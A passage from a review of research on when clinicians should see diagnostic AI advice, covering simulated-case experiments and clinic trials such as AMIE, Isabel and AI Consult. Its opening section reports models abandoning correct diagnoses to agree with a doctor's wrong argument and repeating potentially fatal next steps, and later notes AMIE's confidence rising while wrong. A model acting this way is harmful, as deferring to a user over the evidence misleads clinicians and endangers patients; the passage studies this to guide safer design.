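The researchers also had the imaginary doctor argue with the model after it chose a diagnosis. Sometimes the doctor argued for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong, and sometimes for a plausible wrong one when the model was right.

| Model | Change after misleading input (percentage points) | Gave up a right diagnosis when the doctor argued for a wrong one | Gave up a wrong diagnosis when the doctor argued for the right one |
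|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | −17.2 | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3, without extra reasoning | −11.7 | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-5, without extra reasoning | −10.4 | 46% | 86% |
| Qwen3, with extra reasoning | −3.9 | 7% | 12% |
| GPT-5, with extra reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 | 6% to 7% | 26% to 28% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 agreed with the doctor almost regardless of who was right, so a doctor would learn very little from discussing a case with them. The models with extra reasoning were much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost no accuracy after misleading input. GPT-4o lost the most and is the closest of these models to the one in the trial, so the trial's model may have copied doctors more than a newer model would.

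Language models repeat bad plans just as they repeat bad diagnoses. Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. Of the steps they rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%.

No doctors read the models' replies in the study, so it measured how much the advice worsened, not whether patients were harmed. The misleading input was also worse than most doctors' mistakes because it combined a missing diagnosis with several poor decisions. But some models' training data may have included these published cases, which would have made those models harder to mislead.

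### Remedies for copying

One remedy is to let the model reason for longer, which reduced the loss for GPT-5 and Qwen3 but made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Running the same case through a model many times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the replies reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32% to 5%, averaged across the models. It also discarded some good advice, keeping about 73% of the expert's helpful steps.

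Lopez and colleagues tested a simpler remedy with three models, adding the sentence "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the doctor's input. They also tested an instruction that described the user as an inexperienced clinician. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, either change restored the correct diagnoses that misleading input had removed from the list, while keeping the benefit of expert input. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were similar. However, neither change reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

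Software could include the added sentence every time. If doctors had to decide when to include it, it would be of little use, because they are poor judges of when they are wrong. In the experiment, the sentence accompanied both the expert's input and the misleading input, and it did no measurable harm.

For models that readily agree with the user, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" order, in which the doctor gets the model's list before entering any reasoning. This prevents the model from copying the doctor's reasoning, but a doctor who reads the list straight away loses the protection of having formed a judgement first.

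### Two meanings of "clinician-first"

The doctor can have both of those protections, because "clinician-first" can mean two things. The doctor can record a judgement before seeing the model's advice, or can also show the model that judgement before it gives advice. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' advice-second group did both, but only showing the model their judgement biases its advice.

A GP might write "irritable bowel syndrome" in a box that the software saves but doesn't pass on to the model. The model then works from the patient's information alone, and the GP can compare two opinions that are at least partly independent. This makes the model's answer informative whether it agrees with the GP or suggests something else, such as ovarian cancer. Radiologists in the X-ray experiment worked this way, since the program had no access to their provisional readings.

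The GP may then want to discuss the disagreement with the model. The model's original answer is already on the screen by then, so the GP can go back to it if the model switches to the GP's view too easily.

It would be harder to keep the GP's opinion from the model in a real consultation than in the trial, where everyone had the same written case, so the doctor's opinion could reach the model only if the doctor pasted it in. GPs' notes reflect what they think. In the consultations with actors, most of what GPs wrote down related to their final diagnosis. A model that reads such notes at the end of a visit may repeat the GP's view even if the GP never typed a diagnosis. Early suggestions based on the record and the reason for encounter largely avoid this, because the GP has not yet asked or written anything about the new problem.

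### Other trials from 2025 and 2026

The recommendation that doctors reason first has spread faster than the evidence for it. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, an article on medical training, describes an "AI-first" and a "reasoning-first" pathway and warns that the AI-first pathway may encourage anchoring. It says both pathways are conceptual and have not been experimentally validated.

Few other recent studies have compared the two orders. Huang, Ling and colleagues did so in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), using 82 cases of hormonal disease and a model called PULSE, which was right about 57% of the time on its own. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then again after reading PULSE's answers. Six other doctors, three of them less experienced residents, saw its answers alongside the cases from the start.

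The two groups were similarly accurate. Final diagnoses were right in 48% to 56% of cases in the first group, depending on the doctor, and in 45% to 62% in the second. Surprisingly, doctors who had reasoned first ended up closer to the model. The doctor was right and the model wrong, or the reverse, in 6% to 15% of their cases, compared with 12% to 37% for doctors who saw the model's answers from the start.

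This is the opposite of the X-ray result and of what would follow from the anchoring argument. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors who had the advice from the start treated it as one more source of information. But they do not report assigning doctors to the two orders at random, and the groups were very small and differed in experience. The result shows only that seeing advice early need not make a doctor follow it more closely.

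Most other trials have varied whether doctors had a model, not when they saw its advice. The kidney trial always had doctors answer first, and only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This is weaker support for that order than it seems, because the 69 appear to be all the right first answers in the group, including those for which GPT-5 was also right. The risk from a wrong suggestion was therefore probably higher than one in 69. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) includes a later experiment, from April 2026, in which 101 doctors each worked with GPT-5.4 on some cases and with ordinary resources on others, but it did not vary when they saw the model's advice either. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* did vary the timing, but measured how much patients would trust the doctor.

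### How far the results apply to general practice

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model and the doctor both had the full history, examination and test results before the model suggested anything, even when its advice came first. As in the Canadian experiment, doctors did not gather information, so the advice could not change what they asked. The result is therefore much more relevant to whether doctors should form a judgement before seeing advice than to whether a GP should see suggestions at the start of a visit.

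The doctors were also very different from typical GPs. Sixty-eight of the 70 specialised in internal medicine and two in family medicine, and they came from large teaching hospitals. Doctors in the advice-first group spent an average of 10 minutes 31 seconds on each case, about as long as a GP appointment, but they did not have to talk to anyone during that time.

The trial also did not give any group deliberately wrong advice, whereas the trial by Qazi and colleagues gave it to some doctors. The model alone scored as well as the doctors who used it, so reasoning first had little bad advice to protect them from. Showing doctors the advice first should work well with a model this accurate. The trial does not show how the two orders would compare on cases the model gets wrong.

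A Spanish experiment came closer to general practice, though it did not compare the doctor going first with the model going first. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In about half of them, a second system listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask, updating them as the doctor and patient talked. The researchers' affiliations included the system's maker.

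After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the system and 62% without it. They put it first in 57% with the system and 48% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the system.

Cusacovich and colleagues also looked at the consultations in which the system's leading suggestion was wrong. Doctors who could see the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time. Doctors who could not see it, because the system ran in the background, still gave that diagnosis 39% of the time. The 17-point difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval −3 to 37). Doctors and the system could make the same mistake even when the suggestion was hidden, because the system had only the information that the doctor's questions drew out. Questions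 that led in the wrong direction could therefore mislead the system even though it had no access to the doctor's opinion.

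## Evidence from working clinics

Experiments with simulated patients can compare early and late advice directly, but they cannot show whether real patients end up better off. Four recent studies tested diagnostic systems in working clinics and hospitals, but none compared advice given at different times.

| System | When the advice arrived | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE, Boston | Before the appointment, to both patient and doctor | None |
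| A hospital chatbot, Sichuan | Before the appointment, to the patient only | Patients without the chatbot |
| Isabel, Switzerland | After the history and examination | Patients seen in periods without Isabel |
| AI Consult, Kenya | As the clinician filled in the record | Patients of clinicians without the tool |

### Advice before the visit

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google language model system that interviews patients by text. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of AMIE at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Google's parent company paid for the study. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in *The Lancet* in October 2026.

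The patients had each booked an urgent but non-emergency appointment about a single complaint. Up to five days beforehand, they chatted with AMIE while a doctor watched over a video link, ready to step in. AMIE took a history and then told the patient which diagnoses to discuss with their own doctor. One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 attended the appointment. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, although TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the researchers flagged one false statement by AMIE and clarified clinical points in five cases.

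Before the appointment, research staff emailed the doctor the full transcript and a summary. These included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses but not its plan for tests and treatment, which the researchers kept for their own analysis. The doctor could therefore see suggestions before meeting the patient, like the GPs in the early group of the English trial. But AMIE had already taken a full history, so its list was based on much more information than one drawn from the record and the reason for encounter. The patient had also seen the suggestions.

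Many doctors may not have read the material. They returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they said they had not had a chance to look at it. For the other 44 visits, they found it helpful for preparing in 75% of cases and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. The ten doctors interviewed described a shift from gathering information to verifying it.

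That shift might save time, but it could also be a sign of anchoring. A doctor who checks a history that AMIE has assembled may ask fewer open questions and miss whatever AMIE missed. Some of the supervising doctors warned of this risk, but the study did not measure it.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), with it in the top three for 73 (about 75%) and in first place for 55 (56%). These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. The researchers counted a suggestion as correct if it was very close to the final diagnosis, which they took from the patient's records eight weeks later. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed that diagnosis. It was often the conclusion of the doctor who saw the patient, and that doctor might have read AMIE's list first. If the list influenced the doctor, AMIE could be counted as correct because of its own suggestion. Accuracy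 was still high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

AMIE may also have had a form of premature closure. When its final list was right, its early list had usually been much better than in the cases it got wrong, and the list improved as the conversation went on. When the final list was wrong, further questions did not improve it, but AMIE's confidence rose anyway, so a doctor could not have told from its confidence that the list was wrong.

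Independent reviewers rated AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' as similar in quality. This doesn't show how well the doctors would have done without AMIE, because they had access to its list. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, acknowledge that without a control group the study can't quantify AMIE's benefit over ordinary care. The same problem limits the Japanese hospital study of Ubie's program.

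### Advice that reaches the doctor through the patient

A computer's advice can affect a doctor who never sees it. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomised 12,498 online appointments at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, where patients book directly with specialists and visits last about nine minutes. In half of the appointments, the patient received a link to a medical chatbot right after booking, on average about a day before the visit.

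Two-thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. When the chatbot mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time, and when it mentioned antibiotics, it added a warning 87.6% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients asked about tests in only 8.5% of their messages, but tests came up in 58.2% of the replies.

Doctors' decisions moved in the same direction. Among the 11,666 visits that took place, patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription (the average was 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test (the average was 23%). Only 17% of the patients with access had used the chatbot. Assuming that access made no difference to patients who didn't use it, Chen and colleagues estimate that using the chatbot lowered the chance of a prescription by 27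 points and raised the chance of a test by 16.

The effects were larger among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, and mostly absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow the doctor. The doctors did not start treating their other patients differently, and the effect on their practice disappeared when the experiment ended. This suggests the advice worked through what individual patients said or asked for.

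Clinics don't fully control when a doctor hears a computer's advice, although a clinician-first workflow assumes they do. Software can hide its suggestions until the doctor has recorded a judgement, but a patient may open the consultation by saying that a chatbot suggested a scan. This must already be common, since Chen and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week.

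The experiment did not measure whether diagnoses were correct, so it cannot show whether the advice helped patients. Doctors in China often prescribe too much, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some of the prescriptions that were not written may have been necessary. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks. This difference was only marginally significant, and patients may have stayed away for reasons other than better health.

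Chen and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Tao and colleagues of a chatbot that took a history and suggested preliminary diagnoses before specialist appointments. The chatbot shortened consultations and improved coordination. This is better evidence of a benefit than the Boston study, but shorter consultations do not necessarily lead to more accurate diagnoses.

### Advice during the visit

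In February 2025, Hautz and colleagues published the results of DDX-BRO, a Swiss trial of Isabel. They studied 1,204 adults who came to four emergency departments with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. Each department alternated between periods with Isabel and periods without it. During the Isabel periods, nurses urged the doctor to consult it right after the history and examination, and reminded the doctor at least twice if necessary. The reminders were a response to the low voluntary use of older systems.

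The suggestions came after the doctor had questioned and examined the patient, but while there was still time to order tests. The main outcome was a sign that the diagnosis might have been poor: within 14 days, the patient died, sought unscheduled care or received a different diagnosis, or needed intensive care soon after admission to a ward. This happened to 18% of patients in each group, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.3).

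That interval includes both a useful benefit and a similar amount of harm, since the rate was 18% without Isabel and the true rate with it could be between about 14% and 23%. The outcome was also an imprecise measure of diagnosis. Specialists reviewed the records of 50 patients who met it and found a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in only 54%. The others might have returned to a doctor for reasons that no list of diagnoses could have changed. Doctors in both groups also had to discuss every patient with a senior colleague, who may have caught some of the same errors as Isabel.

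AI Consult gives its advice while the clinician is writing. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The staff were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with the tool and 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347.

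As the clinician fills in the electronic record, the software automatically sends the entries to GPT-4o, which checks them and returns a colour: green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool covering 39,849 visits, gives diagnosis and treatment as examples of when it responds.

This is largely a clinician-first workflow, because the tool comments on a decision the clinician has already entered. But the model also receives the clinician's opinion. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o was the model most easily misled by a doctor's mistakes, so it might have accepted some wrong diagnoses in Kenya because the clinician had written them down. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, but that review cannot show how often the tool marked a wrong entry green.

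The panel judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of the red alerts. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. So most were willing to change something they had already entered, whereas GPs in the late groups of the online trials rarely changed their diagnosis. As in the trial by Everett and colleagues, this may be because the advice was more specific. Even so, the panel thought the clinician's response to the alert was justified in only 28% of cases.

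### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues' main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool, though the interval includes no difference.

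The result probably changed direction because the proportion of patients whose clinician had the tool varied widely between clinics. One clinic had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, while another had 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment failed more often at clinics where most patients had a clinician with the tool, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

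The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These ratings may overstate the improvement in care, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. The researchers found no clear improvement in any of the particular decisions they checked, such as antibiotic use and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

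Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, which may have left fewer errors for the tool to prevent. The tool's effect could also differ among GPs, who have much more training than clinical officers. A University of Birmingham press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, includes a similar caution about richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

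### How many patients a trial of timing would need

Comparing the results of these studies does not establish the best time for advice. Isabel's late suggestions made no measurable difference in Switzerland, but the reason may have been the program, the patients or the senior doctors who checked every case, rather than the timing. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to give the same program's suggestions to some clinicians before their first question and to others after they had reached a diagnosis.

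The Swiss trial had most of what such a comparison requires. Nurses entered each patient's age, sex and main symptom into Isabel before the doctor took a history. The trial could have included a third group of doctors who saw a list of suggested diagnoses at that point.

The main obstacle is the number of patients a trial needs. Agweyu and colleagues planned their Kenyan trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a very large effect for any diagnostic tool. Detecting smaller effects requires far more patients. The table gives rough estimates of how many patients a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting each difference, using the Kenyan trial's allowance for patients of the same clinician tending to have similar results.

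| Comparison | Rates to tell apart | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, without and with a tool | 2.0% and 1.5% | 32,000 |
| Treatment failure, with late and early advice | 1.75% and 1.5% | 120,000 |
| Hospital admission or death, without and with a tool | 0.37% and 0.27% | 180,000 |

The first row assumes a benefit about as large as the Kenyan trial's best estimate. The second assumes that early advice provides all of that benefit and late advice provides half. A trial of timing has to be larger because both groups receive help, so the difference between them is smaller.

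Comparing serious outcomes takes the most patients because these outcomes are rare, and the precision of a comparison depends mainly on how many events occur. In Kenya, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital. A group that would average 17 such events could easily have 13 or 21 by chance, so a real reduction of a quarter could not be distinguished from luck. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in these events took more than 100,000 patients in simulations, and they decided not to extend the trial.

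Counting diagnostic errors instead would make a trial more manageable. If GPs misdiagnosed 5% of patients and early suggestions helped as much as they did in the English trial, about 16,000 patients would be enough to compare early suggestions with none. But researchers would need to know the correct diagnosis for every patient, and many illnesses in general practice clear up before anyone confirms what they were.
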